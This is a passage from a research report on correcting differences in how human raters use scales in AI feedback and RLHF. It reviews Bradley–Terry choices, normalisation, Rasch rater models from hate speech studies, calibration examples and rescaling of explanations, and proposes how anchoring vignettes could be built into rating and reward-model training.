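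Many projects don't tell raters which role they have. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or personal opinion. Researchers on a 2022 Anthropic project mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Some of the difference between raters may therefore come from the roles they assumed. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. A company that did this could correct ratings of factual accuracy and leave ratings of offensiveness uncorrected.

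### Preserving disagreement or setting a common standard

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label from Somewhere* for keeping raters' differences. They asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts and explain which parts of their identity or experience had influenced their judgements, then interviewed five of them. Different parts of people's backgrounds mattered for different texts, so a fixed list of demographic facts would have missed much of what influenced them. The researchers object to averaging ratings because it hides who held which view and why, and lets the best-represented groups set the norm for everyone.

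The study is small and shows how people explain their judgements, which may not be how they reached them. But the objection is stronger against anchors than against ordinary averaging. After averaging, a researcher can still find the minority in the individual ratings. If a company keeps only corrected ratings, those may no longer show the minority.

Raw ratings are a poor way to respect disagreement. If only a few people rate each output, a model trained on their scores can become strict about one request and lenient about a similar one because different people rated them, an inconsistency that reflects nobody's values. And if people's ratings can make a prank look as bad as a war crime, some of the differences between their scores come from how they use the scale rather than from real disagreement.

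A common standard also makes it clearer who is responsible. Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who weigh conflicting principles but work within a system of precedent and review. Raters have similar discretion with far less scrutiny. Coyne adds that developers remain fully responsible when raters only extend the designers' judgement, whereas the other two roles let developers shift some responsibility to the raters.

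The argument for a common standard is convincing for factual accuracy and instruction-following, where a rater who sees a response differently from others has usually made a mistake. It is much weaker for offensiveness and political neutrality. A company may still apply one standard to those qualities, but it would be choosing whose values count, and it should say so instead of presenting the result as a correction for how raters use the scale.

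## Can simpler methods make raters comparable without anchors?

In RLHF, raters mostly choose the better of two outputs, which avoids the problem of raters using a rating scale differently. Companies that already collect these comparisons may have little reason to pay for anchors. Where they do need ratings, they could adjust the scores statistically, train raters to use the scale the same way, or have a language model rewrite the scores.

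### What a plain choice removes

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of such choices in RLHF, shows why a rater's strictness has no effect on them. It gives the chance that a rater picks output 1 over output 2 as

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂)))

where u₁ and u₂ are the latent quality of the two outputs. If a strict rater marks everything down by an amount c, the difference becomes (u₁ − c) − (u₂ − c), which is still u₁ − u₂. The reward model learns from the same differences, so the rater's strictness never reaches it.

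Asking raters to choose between outputs completely removes the effect of their strictness. Anchors cannot do this, because the correction has to estimate each rater's strictness from a few ratings and will get it somewhat wrong. So the objection to anchors is right when raters only choose between outputs.

Raters' choices still reflect any preference that favours one output over the other. The rater who liked long strings of emojis would pick the longer string in most pairs. Anchors wouldn't remove such preferences either, because they correct only for differences in how raters use the scale.

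### Where thresholds come back

Comparing two outputs cancels out a rater's strictness, but it also removes information about how harmful each output is. Suppose a rater compares outputs with harm levels of 70 and 90 and picks the first as less harmful. The rater would make the same choice if the levels were 10 and 30, so a reward model trained only on choices learns that the first output is less harmful but not whether it is acceptable. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* that an AI-generated image can win a comparison because it is good or because the other image is weak. They consider comparisons easier for raters and usually more consistent, but chose direct ratings because the images used for comparison soon become outdated as models improve.

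A company can add a "both are bad" option or ask for a safe/unsafe label, but then each rater needs a threshold for "bad" or "unsafe".

Thresholds also return when raters say how much better one output is than another, because subtracting one output's level from the other's doesn't remove the thresholds for "slightly" and "much". Even a "tie" option involves a threshold, and some raters will call a small difference a tie while others won't.

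This matters most when a company adds up the strength of preferences across people. Suppose three raters compare outputs A and B, with "slightly better" counting as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3. Two of them see A as 20 points better, and the third sees B as 30 points better. If all three use "better" for differences between 15 and 40 points, A wins by 4 to 2. But if the first two call the same 20 points "slightly better" and the third calls the same 30 points "much better", B wins by 3 to 2.

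The company could count only which output each rater prefers, as the early Anthropic project did. A would then win by two votes to one, regardless of the words the raters used. But this treats a trivial preference and a strong one alike, which may do more harm than good if the third rater has noticed dangerous medical advice.

Pooled choices also give some information about the strength of a preference, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a difference from how often people choose the same output. If the difference is 2 units, raters should pick the better output 88% of the time. If half the raters choose at random, the share falls to 69%, and a model that treats all raters alike will estimate a difference of only 0.8. Choices from a careless group and a careful group therefore aren't directly comparable, even though thresholds aren't involved.

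### Subtracting each rater's average

For numerical ratings, the simplest correction subtracts a rater's average and divides by the spread of that rater's scores:

corrected rating = (rating − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Standardizing each rater's scores gives every rater the same average, whether they give mostly 4s or mostly 2s, and the same spread, whether they use the whole scale or only the middle. It needs no extra ratings and works well if every rater has judged the same outputs, or a large random sample from the same pool, because differences in the outputs then can't explain a large difference between raters' averages.

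Normalising each rater's scores fails if raters have judged different kinds of outputs. Suppose one rater sees outputs with harm levels of 20, 30 and 40, another sees outputs at 60, 70 and 80, and both report these levels exactly. After normalisation, both have scores of −1, 0 and 1, so the output at 40 looks more harmful than the one at 60. Similarly, a company that normalised each month's ratings separately could not see its models becoming safer, because every month would have the same average.

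Even random assignment doesn't help much if each person rates only a few outputs. If harm levels have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of five random outputs will typically be about 9 points from the average of the whole pool. Ali and colleagues' raters each saw five outputs, so subtracting each rater's average could add more error than it removes. With 400 outputs per rater, the typical error would be only 1 point. When rating harm, many raters will also see only harmless outputs and give them all a 1, so their ratings can't be divided by their spread, which is zero.

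If a rater sees more harm than other people do in every output, normalisation also removes that difference of opinion, as a correction based on anchors would.

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) mention a published rescaling method called calibrated sigma, but they didn't compare it with their own because it keeps each rater's ranking of examples unchanged. However, rescaling can still change the order of two outputs judged by different raters, and those are the comparisons that differences in scale use distort.

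### A model built on overlapping judgements

A better correction uses the outputs that several people have judged. In the largest example, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), 11,143 crowd workers in the United States rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

Raters answered ten questions about each comment that targeted a group. The first nine covered the comment's sentiment, whether it was respectful, insulting, humiliating or dehumanising, whether it presented the group as inferior, whether it attacked or defended the group, and whether it called for violence or genocide. The last asked directly whether the comment was hate speech. Most questions had five possible answers.

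Kennedy and colleagues combined the answers with a many-facet Rasch model, which researchers developed for exams marked by several judges. It describes the choice between two neighbouring answers, k − 1 and k:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Here pₖ is the chance that rater j gives answer k to question i about comment n, with higher answers meaning more hateful. θₙ is the comment's latent hatefulness. δᵢ is the question's difficulty, which is high for the question about genocide because few comments call for genocide. αⱼ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of moving up to answer k.

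A severe rater in this model needs more convincing that a comment is hateful and so gives lower hate scores, just as a severe examiner gives lower marks. Suppose θₙ − δᵢ − τₖ is 0.5. A rater with a severity of 0 will choose the more hateful of the two answers 62% of the time, and one with a severity of 1 will choose it 38% of the time. This model moves all of a rater's thresholds up or down together, whereas V-Dem's model estimates separate thresholds for each expert.

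The model can separate comments from raters for much the same reason that plain choices remove strictness. Suppose a rater answers a yes/no question about two comments and says yes to only one of them. According to the model, the odds that it was the first rather than the second are

exp(θ₁ − δ − α) / exp(θ₂ − δ − α) = exp(θ₁ − θ₂)

A rater's severity cancels out when we compare comments that the same person judged. When many people judge overlapping sets of comments, these comparisons place all the comments on one scale, and the model can then be used to estimate how severe each person was.

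### How the hate speech raters were linked

The links depended on careful planning. Each rater received 26 comments, of which 20 were new and six came from a small reference set chosen to cover six levels, from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Four people were due to rate each new comment, while each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings. The researchers also spread the new comments across the expected range so that nobody would see only mild or only extreme ones.

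The six reference comments served as shared anchors and made up nearly a quarter of each person's work, so the most ambitious rater model in this area isn't really an alternative to anchoring.

The researchers checked that all raters and comments were connected in a single network. The longest path between any two of them had six steps, and the average was 3.6. Short paths are useful because errors accumulate along them. If comparing two raters through shared comments has a typical error of 5 points, a chain of four such comparisons has a typical error of about 10 points. Widely shared reference comments shorten these chains.

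The model estimated raters' severity precisely, with a reliability of 0.94, so only about 6% of the variation in the estimates came from error. But each person could give up to 260 answers, ten for each of 26 comments. Someone who gave one harm score to each of 26 AI outputs would provide much less information about their severity.

### What the correction changed

The model adjusts each comment's score for the severity of its raters. In an illustrative table, Kennedy and colleagues show one comment with raters whose severities are 0.9, −0.1, −0.5 and 1.2, and another with raters at 0.3, 0.4, −0.6 and −1.5. The first group is about 0.73 more severe on average, so for equally hateful comments, its typical odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers would be about half those of the second group. An ordinary average would therefore make the first comment look milder than it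 should.

But the researchers don't compare scores with and without the severity correction, so their results don't show how much the correction improved the scores. They did train language models to predict a comment's corrected score from its text, and the best predictions correlated at about 0.84 with the corrected scores. This shows only that the models could learn those scores.

The share of raters who said a comment was hate speech correlated at 0.60 with the final score. The final score is more detailed, but it uses ten questions and corrects for rater severity, and this comparison also doesn't show how much each contributed.

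Some evidence suggests that the scale works as intended. The questions fell in the expected order, from negative sentiment, the easiest for a comment to rate high on, to genocide, the hardest. The average score of the reference comments also rose from level to level. But hostile comments scored nearly the same as dehumanising ones, and violent comments nearly the same as genocidal ones, so the researchers considered merging those levels.

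The final analysis left out 31.6% of the raters. Some had given erratic answers, and others had said that hardly any comments targeted a group, which let them skip most of the questions. The researchers also dropped raters with extreme severity estimates. Dropping them makes the results easier to model, but their ratings are the ones that most need correction.

Kennedy and colleagues also question the common practice of judging ratings by how well raters agree. Two raters who differ in severity should give different answers to the same question, and the model requires only that each rater be consistent. Disagreement between a strict and a lenient rater would then be harmless, provided that each rater's severity stayed constant.

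### One number per rater is not enough

Later work on the same comments shows that raters don't always stay equally strict. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, estimated each rater's severity twice, once for comments about Black people and once for comments about white people. They could compare the two estimates for 4,276 raters.

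The median Black rater had 1.42 times the odds of moving up to a more hateful rating when a comment targeted Black people rather than white people. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97, almost no difference. Individuals varied widely in both groups. The difference also varied with raters' politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not significantly with their income or education.

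A single severity score averages over these differences. A Black rater who is strict about racist comments and lenient about others could have the same average severity as someone who is equally strict about all comments, and the correction would adjust both raters' scores by the same amount. A company could estimate severity separately for each topic, but that takes many more ratings. The 4,276 raters judged no more than about six of the relevant comments each on average, too few to estimate precisely how one person's severity differs between the two targets.

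Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling these differences "bias" because there is no agreed true answer about how hateful a comment is. Kennedy and colleagues call severity both a rater's "perspective" and "survey interpretation bias". The mathematics is the same under either name, but someone who thinks of severity as bias will be more willing to remove it. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) still uses the corrected score as its measure of hate speech, so a decision made in the original analysis continues to affect new research.

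### Recent rater models for AI

Seven years later, Sachdeva and Boudol reused 70 of the shared reference comments, this time having nine language models rate them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They fixed the comments' hate scores and the difficulty of the questions at the values estimated from the human ratings, so the models' severities were on the same scale as people's. All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be closer to human severity or stricter about what counted as hate.

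The models didn't use the scale consistently either. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose more hateful answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up one answer fell by nearly half. The models' severity also varied with whom a comment targeted. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group, it differed significantly from the model's usual level.

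A company that checked only agreement would have missed another problem with the nine models' answers about whether comments called for violence. The models agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the estimated thresholds between the five answers were out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably mark a more violent comment.

Other researchers now use similar models for judgements of AI-generated text and related tasks. *VetScore* (2026) estimates how harmful each claim in answers to veterinary questions could be and gives every rater separate thresholds. The thresholds differed substantially, and at least one pair was out of order. This study is one of the closest examples to harm ratings in AI feedback, and it suggests that moving all of a rater's thresholds together may be too simple.

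*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a Rasch model for ratings of summaries, with one set of thresholds for all human raters and another for all language models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, cites Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) on using item response theory to correct human labels in AI evaluation. Companies could therefore use existing statistical methods.

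The standard models still assume that a rater's severity doesn't change during the job. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises this assumption and the assumption that a rater is equally severe towards everything they judge. Both are doubtful for people who rate AI outputs, because their standards may drift over weeks and differ between topics.

### Training raters on examples

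Companies can also try to get raters to use the scale the same way from the start by writing clearer instructions, showing examples with known answers, or excluding people who fail a test.

Clearer wording can help considerably. In a pilot, Otani and colleagues asked raters to score images on an ordinary five-point scale. Agreement was 0.18 for general quality and only 0.07 for how well an image matched its caption. They then described the categories more precisely and, instead of general quality, asked whether an image looked real or AI-generated. Agreement rose to 0.39 on that question and 0.26 on caption match. Some of the first increase may have come from asking an easier question, since looking real isn't the same as being good.

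Screening had mixed effects. When Otani and colleagues added a short test of whether people could assess image quality and match text to images, agreement about captions rose from 0.26 to 0.40, but agreement about realism fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37. The raters' location mattered more. Limiting the job to English-speaking countries lowered the average realism score for AI-generated images from 3.81 to 2.83 out of 5 and raised agreement from 0.11 to 0.39. Raters hired without this limit also worked faster, and the researchers suspect that they weren't paying attention. If a group is inattentive, correcting its average would make its ratings look comparable, but they still wouldn't be useful.

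Examples can also influence raters without any explanation of the right answer. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, ran 17 experiments with 1,640 people who rated the sentiment of customer reviews from 1 to 5. People gave lower scores after first seeing very positive reviews, and higher scores after first seeing very negative ones.

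The researchers then chose three "calibration reviews" for people to rate before the main 15. The first was neither very positive nor very negative, the second was extremely negative, and the third was close to neutral. They also preferred reviews that earlier raters had agreed on. They measured error as the distance from a large group's average score, leaving out the part that is unavoidable when people must choose a whole number.

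| Reviews rated first | Average error on the main reviews |
|---|---|
| Three chosen calibration reviews | 0.47 |
| Three random reviews | 0.54 |
| None | 0.58 |

The chosen reviews also reduced error by about 23% for another set of food reviews and by 24% for hotel reviews, even though the researchers had developed their selection rules on food. The benefit came mostly at the start. On the first five reviews, the error was 0.46 with the chosen calibration reviews and 0.61 without any. People without them improved and had about the same error by the end of the 15 reviews. A few examples at the start might therefore make little difference to the total error of someone who rates hundreds of AI outputs.

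Toker and colleagues gave raters no feedback, so this wasn't training in the usual sense. It probably worked by showing people the range of the scale before their ratings counted. Rating several earlier years may have helped V-Dem's recruits in a similar way.

The measure of success is also a problem for AI feedback. The "true" score was the average of many people's scores, so lower error meant that raters had moved closer to the majority. That's reasonable for the sentiment of a hotel review, where a reader is trying to work out what the writer felt. But if raters moved closer to the majority about whether an output was offensive, the company might have lost the minority's view.

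Explicit training works best when the answers it teaches are facts. For example, a company can teach raters that five sentences break a three-sentence limit. For harm, the "known" answer is usually the company's judgement, so raters who learn it are, in Coyne's terms, extending the designers' judgement. Even after training, some raters may remain stricter than others, as happened with the three teaching assistants who graded the politics exams.

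### Rescaling scores from written explanations

A rating contains little information about why someone gave it, so another approach uses the rater's own words. In 2023, Wadhwa and colleagues asked eight crowd workers to judge whether AI-generated answers to questions about news articles were complete. Five of the workers judged each answer, rating it as complete or as missing minor, major or all information, and explained their decisions in writing. This produced 12,600 judgements.

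The researchers then asked GPT-4, now several generations old, for a score from 0 to 100 based on the article, the rater's label and the explanation. They also gave it scoring rules, such as deducting 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major part of the answer. The researchers rescaled only these two middle labels, because explanations for "complete" and "missing all" rarely contained enough detail to justify different scores.

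To check the results, three experts read 145 of the judgements and scored them using the same rules. The average error is the distance between each method's scores and the average of the experts' scores:

| Method | All labels | Missing minor | Missing major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores for each label (100, 70, 30 and 0) | 10.1 | 15.1 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4 without scoring rules | 12.9 | 15.6 | 19.8 |
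| GPT-4 with scoring rules | 8.1 | 7.9 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4's average score for each label, with scoring rules | 8.4 | 8.7 | 14.1 |

GPT-4 with the scoring rules came closer to the experts overall than the fixed scores did, but the last row shows that most of this improvement didn't depend on reading each explanation separately. Giving every "missing minor" judgement GPT-4's average score for that label, instead of 70, was nearly as accurate as scoring each one separately. For "missing major", the original fixed score of 30 was more accurate than either version of GPT-4's scores.

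The experts had also read the raters' explanations instead of judging the AI answers afresh. Their scores are therefore a good test of whether GPT-4 can turn an explanation into a number as a person would, but not of whether the new scores are closer to the answers' true completeness.

Rescaling didn't increase agreement between raters. The average rank correlation between two raters was 0.33 with the original labels and 0.32 with GPT-4's scores. Wadhwa and colleagues see this as a success because they wanted finer scores that preserved real disagreement. The result is less encouraging for making raters comparable, because the correlation should have risen if differences in scale use had caused much of the disagreement and rescaling had removed them.

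The scoring rules may explain why it didn't. Suppose two raters notice the same missing sentence, but one calls it minor and the other major. If GPT-4 follows the label, the first judgement gets between 70 and 95 points and the second gets 60 at most, so the scores still reflect the raters' different thresholds even though their explanations are the same. A company could have the model score the explanations without the labels, but a vague explanation such as "some details are missing" would give the model too little information to score accurately.

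Current language models read much better than GPT-4 did in 2023, so they might follow explanations more closely. But they cannot recover reasons that a rater didn't write down, and they have their own habits in using a scale. Sachdeva and Boudol's results suggest that a rescaling model might apply different standards to different groups or respond to the order of the questions. Using one model would at least keep its general strictness the same for all raters.

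### What shared anchors add and when overlap is enough

Anchors add nothing when raters only choose which output they prefer. If raters also report how strongly they prefer it, having them all rate the same few pairs would help to estimate each rater's thresholds. Having them all rate the same single outputs could do the same for "both are bad" and safe/unsafe labels.

Anchors would improve normalisation by giving it a common reference. The company would subtract each rater's average rating of the anchors instead of their average rating of everything they saw. In the earlier example, both raters reported harm levels exactly, so they would rate anchors at 30 and 70 as 30 and 70. The company would then subtract 50 from both raters' scores, which would correctly keep the output at 40 below the one at 60.

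In a rater model, anchors connect people who would otherwise have no outputs in common. They can also connect raters from different years, or people and language models, as the hate speech comments did. Anchors that raters haven't discussed would show whether training worked and whether its effects last. For rescaling, anchors would show whether the language model gives similar scores to different people's explanations of the same output, though differences could also come from what those people saw in it.

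Raters can often be made comparable without anchors if enough of their ordinary assignments overlap. Suppose each person judges 300 randomly assigned outputs, and two other people also judge each of those outputs. Every rater then shares all 300 outputs with other raters, so six anchors would add little information. The company only needs to check that shared outputs connect all the raters, that no important connection depends on one or two people, and that everyone has judged enough severe outputs to estimate their higher thresholds.

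Anchors are more useful if a company uses separate groups of raters, collects ratings at different times, or rarely sends the same output to more than one person. They are also useful if severe outputs are so rare that random assignment would give many raters none. But adding six anchors would more than double the work for people who rate only five outputs each, like Ali and colleagues' participants. In that case, asking for plain choices may be better, unless the company needs to know whether an output is acceptable.

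## How could anchors be built into the collection and use of AI feedback?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of anchoring vignettes on AI feedback. The closest work uses similar tools for other purposes. In *Activating the Annotator*, raters read a vignette of 80 to 150 words, such as one about a boycott of a bakery that celebrated a minority religious holiday, and an AI system then interviewed them. Those vignettes deliberately take no position, so that any opinion comes from the participant, whereas an anchor has to show a level that everyone recognises. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) uses anchor statements to place survey answers written by language models on a scale. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest using their rescaling method for RLHF, but the method has no anchors. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*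 (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course on applying survey methods to data labelling, recommends pilots, random order and test questions, but not anchoring vignettes.

The design below is therefore a proposal. It combines advice from survey research with calculations on made-up numbers.

### One quality per scale

A company would start by deciding what its raters should rate. *Anchoring Vignettes* advises researchers to make all the vignettes for a question about a single quality, and notes that writing them often reveals another quality nobody had noticed. Suppose a company tries to write five anchors for "harm", and one output insults the user while another gives bad medical advice. Two raters can agree about how insulting and how dangerous these outputs are and still disagree about which is more harmful, because the scale has no rule for weighing an insult against an injury. The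 company would do better to ask about offensiveness and risk of injury separately, with anchors for each. King (2013), in *What to do about Biases in Survey Research*, considers writing vignettes worthwhile even for researchers who never run the survey.

The company also has to choose a rating scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and found that people and language models agreed best on 0–5. It's evidence about agreement between people and models, not among people. The raters in that experiment could also use fractions, which would suit anchors well, because a rater could use a score like 3.4 to separate two similar anchors that whole numbers would force into a tie.

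### Writing and piloting the anchors

Suppose the quality is the risk of injury to someone who follows the advice, and the prompt asks how to clean the gutters of a house. A set of anchors might look like this:

- The output explains how to secure the ladder and suggests asking someone to hold it.
- It gives the same instructions but leaves out securing the ladder.
- It tells the user to stand on the top rung to reach further.
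- It tells the user to put the ladder on a garden table for extra height.

Everything else about an anchor, including its length, tone and layout, should match an ordinary output, just as the people in survey vignettes should otherwise resemble the respondent. If the table advice also contained spelling mistakes, some raters would mark it down for those. The easiest way to avoid such problems is probably to take a real output and change one fact.

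There is a little evidence that anchor statements work better in plain language. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, the average error fell from 0.53 to 0.18 scale points when the anchors used everyday descriptions of behaviour instead of formal survey language, although there were only 17 test cases. A program matched the texts by similarity, so people might not show the same difference.

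Gutters alone won't do for a company that collects ratings on many subjects, since anchors on one subject may not suit ratings on another.

The company should pilot more anchors than it needs, on people from every group whose ratings it wants to compare, and interview some of them about what they saw in the anchors. It should check the order of the anchors using group averages, because individual raters can easily reverse two close anchors by chance. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 12 points on a 100-point scale, about 28% of raters will reverse two anchors that are really 10 points apart. With 50 raters in a group, the average gap between two anchors has a standard error of about 2.4 points. That is precise enough to show whether a group really sees the anchors in the opposite order, or sees a gap 10 points wider than another group does.

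King and colleagues often let the amount of random error differ between vignettes, because a vignette with unusually noisy ratings is one that respondents have trouble understanding. A company could use the same check to find confusing anchors.

A company should drop anchors that groups rank in different orders, much as V-Dem replaces its weakest vignettes. Dropping them also helps preserve disagreements about values. If people from two countries disagree about which of two jokes is more offensive, and neither joke is an anchor, the correction can't use that disagreement to adjust anyone's thresholds, and the company can still see it in the ordinary ratings. But a pilot can't detect a group that sees every anchor as more harmful by the same amount, and the correction would still mistake its members for strict raters.

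### How many anchors, and where to put them

In surveys for the World Health Organization, King's team usually used five to seven vignettes per question and sometimes up to twelve. *Anchoring Vignettes* suggests a survey within one culture may need far fewer. The spacing of the vignettes matters more than their number. Vignettes work best when they are spread evenly over the range of answers people actually give, and the most useful ones for any one person lie just above and below that person's own answer.

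Most AI outputs are harmless, so anchors spread evenly over the ordinary ratings would nearly all be harmless too, and would contain almost no information about where raters begin to say "unsafe". A company that cares most about that boundary should put several anchors close to it and a few at more severe levels. After piloting the anchors, it could choose among them with King and Wand's entropy measure, which shows how well a set separates people. This check is worthwhile because King found that some sets of vignettes about self-care in China were uninformative.

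The company could also choose the anchors as the job goes on. A rater who calls a middling anchor safe would next get a more severe one, and a rater who calls it unsafe would get a milder one, until the company had narrowed down each rater's threshold. *Anchoring Vignettes* describes a similar idea for telephone surveys but warns that it would need a new statistical method. A model like V-Dem's might work, because it doesn't require everyone to have rated the same cases.

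Twelve anchors add only 4% to the work of rating 300 outputs, but casual users who rate two or three answers can't be expected to rate anchors too.

Anchors can also go out of date as the model improves. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that RLHF differs from most labelling work because the material keeps changing. The model learns from the ratings, and raters then judge the improved model's outputs. Anchors that once covered the whole range of quality could end up far worse than any of the outputs being rated, and raters would start to recognise them. A company could replace a third of its anchors in each round and keep the rest, so that each round shares some with the previous one. It would have to estimate the levels of the new anchors from raters who also judged the old ones.

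### Before, after or mixed in

Survey researchers disagree about when people should see the vignettes. In 2004, King and colleagues advised putting them after the self-rating. *Anchoring Vignettes* adds that if the vignettes came before the self-rating, their influence would depend on which one the respondent read first.

In *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* (2010), Daniel Hopkins and Gary King tested the opposite order, with the vignettes before the self-rating, in randomised experiments using a national telephone survey and an online one. Respondents who got the vignettes first were more likely to define the scale in a common way. Hopkins and King therefore recommend using the vignettes to deliberately influence how people understand the scale.

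A later experiment suggests that vignettes may change more than people's understanding of the scale. In *Question Order and Panel Conditioning Analysing Self-Reported Data* (Paccagnella and Guidolin, 2023), 1,051 Italian bank customers rated how satisfied they were with how easy their bank's website was to navigate. A random half first read about Carl, who checks his account in under a minute, and Marine, who has to phone the call centre to find last month's expenses. Among the 513 people new to the survey, those who read the vignettes first were more satisfied, by 0.38 standard deviations of the random error in perception (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69). Their thresholds didn't differ significantly from those of people who rated themselves first.

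If the vignettes had only taught people how to use the scale, they should have changed the thresholds without changing satisfaction. Reading about Marine's phone call may instead have made people appreciate their own bank. Among the other 538 customers, who had answered the same questions four months earlier, the order made no significant difference to satisfaction. Paccagnella and Guidolin also cite a small experiment with German students that did not confirm the benefit of putting vignettes first, and they don't recommend either order.

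The same thing could happen with AI outputs. After reading that someone should put a ladder on a table, a rater may find ordinary careless advice less dangerous. But a company whose raters each give hundreds of ratings has an option that a short survey lacks. It could openly show everyone the same few examples at the start to explain the scale, then hide a different set of anchors in the normal queue to measure how each person uses it. If the examples make later outputs look milder, they should at least do so similarly for most raters. Ratings of the opening examples shouldn't count towards anyone's thresholds, since people are still working out their standards then.

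Hidden anchors should appear in random order and far apart. *Anchoring Vignettes* warns that people who give the first of several vignettes an unusual rating may feel bound to rate the rest in line with it. This is less likely if they rate thirty other outputs between anchors.

### A worked example

Suppose two raters each score a mild anchor, a severe anchor and one new output for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. King's formula for fine scales converts each rater's scores so that the mild anchor is at 0, the severe anchor is at 1 and the output is between them.

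| | Mild anchor | Severe anchor | New output | Calculation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 40 | 90 | 65 | (65 − 40) / (90 − 40) | 0.50 |
| Rater 2 | 10 | 50 | 40 | (40 − 10) / (50 − 10) | 0.75 |

Rater 1's output has the higher raw score, at 65 against 40 for rater 2's. But it is only halfway between the anchors, while rater 2's output is three-quarters of the way to the severe anchor, so the correction reverses their order.

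The price of this correction is extra random error, because all three ratings contain some. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the corrected score μ is approximately

(σ / D) × √(1 + (1 − μ)² + μ²)

where D is the distance between the two anchor ratings. The 1 under the root comes from the output's own rating, and the other two terms come from the anchors. For rater 1, D is 50 and μ is 0.50. With errors of 12 points, the standard error is 0.24 × √1.5, or 0.29. It would be 0.24 if the company knew exactly how this rater scores the anchors on average.

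Errors of 12 points are realistic. In PluriHarms, the share of people whose scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 15 points implies an error of about 10 points per rating, and the share whose scores differed by more than 30 points implies an error of about 15.

Rater 2's anchors are only 40 points apart, which raises the standard error to 0.38. The difference of 0.25 between the two corrected scores then has a standard error of about 0.48. If the outputs were truly 0.25 apart, errors of this size would still put them in the wrong order about 30% of the time. A reversal based on two anchors and one rating from each person is therefore too uncertain to trust.

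### Errors that more ratings do not remove

The increase in error from 0.24 to 0.29 matters more than its size suggests, because an error in the anchor ratings affects everything the rater scores, not just one output. If rater 1 was distracted and gave the mild anchor 40 instead of the usual 28, all of rater 1's corrected scores near that level will be too low.

Suppose rater 1 scores 100 outputs that all lie about halfway between the anchors. The errors in the individual ratings mostly cancel out and contribute only 0.024 to the error of their average. The anchors contribute 0.17, the same as for one output, and rating another thousand outputs would not reduce that.

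Anchor errors matter less when thousands of people each rate a small random share of the outputs, because some errors are too high and others too low, and the reward model can average over them. But if one person supplies most of the ratings on a topic such as medical advice, the reward model will learn that person's anchor errors as if they were facts about the topic.

More anchor ratings reduce the shared error, which falls from 0.17 to about 0.08 with four ratings at each of the two levels. Four different anchors at each level are better than one repeated four times, because a rater may remember a repeated anchor or react unusually to some detail of it.

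Partial pooling also helps. As V-Dem's model does with its experts' thresholds, it pulls each rater's estimated strictness towards the average. In a simple version, raters differ only in strictness, and the company already knows the anchors' levels from many people's ratings. The weight on a rater's own anchor ratings is then

variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of the estimate)

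Suppose raters' strictness typically differs by 10 points, and one rater scores two anchors an average of 20 points more severely than others do. The error variance is 12² / 2 = 72, so the weight is 100 / 172, or 0.58. The company would correct this rater's scores by about 12 points instead of 20.

The table shows the typical error, in points, that remains in a rater's scores because of strictness if each anchor rating has an error of 12.

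| Typical difference between raters | No correction | Two anchors, no pooling | Two anchors, pooled | Six anchors, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 points | 10.0 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| 20 points | 20.0 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 4.8 |

When raters are already similar, correcting their ratings with two anchors and no pooling adds more error than it removes. Pooling avoids this on average, but it corrects too little for unusual raters, who need correction most.

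### Training the reward model

The simpler of two ways a company can use these estimates is to correct all the ratings first and then train the reward model to predict the corrected scores. Anyone can inspect the corrections before training begins and ask, for example, why the scores from one vendor's raters all moved by 15 points. But ordinary training treats every corrected score as equally reliable. Weighting the scores by their precision would help. In the worked example, rater 2's score would then count about 60% as much as rater 1's.

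The alternative is to estimate the thresholds and train the reward model together. Let R(x, y) be the reward model's score for the harmfulness of output y to prompt x. The chance that rater r gives a rating above category k is

Φ((R(x, y) − τᵣₖ) / σᵣ)

Each rater again has thresholds τᵣₖ and a typical error size σᵣ, as in the model of Pemstein and colleagues, but the reward model's score replaces a country's level of democracy. Training fits the reward model, thresholds and error sizes to make all the ratings, including those of the anchors, as probable as possible. Afterwards the company keeps only R, reverses its sign so that less harm means more reward, and uses it to train the language model.

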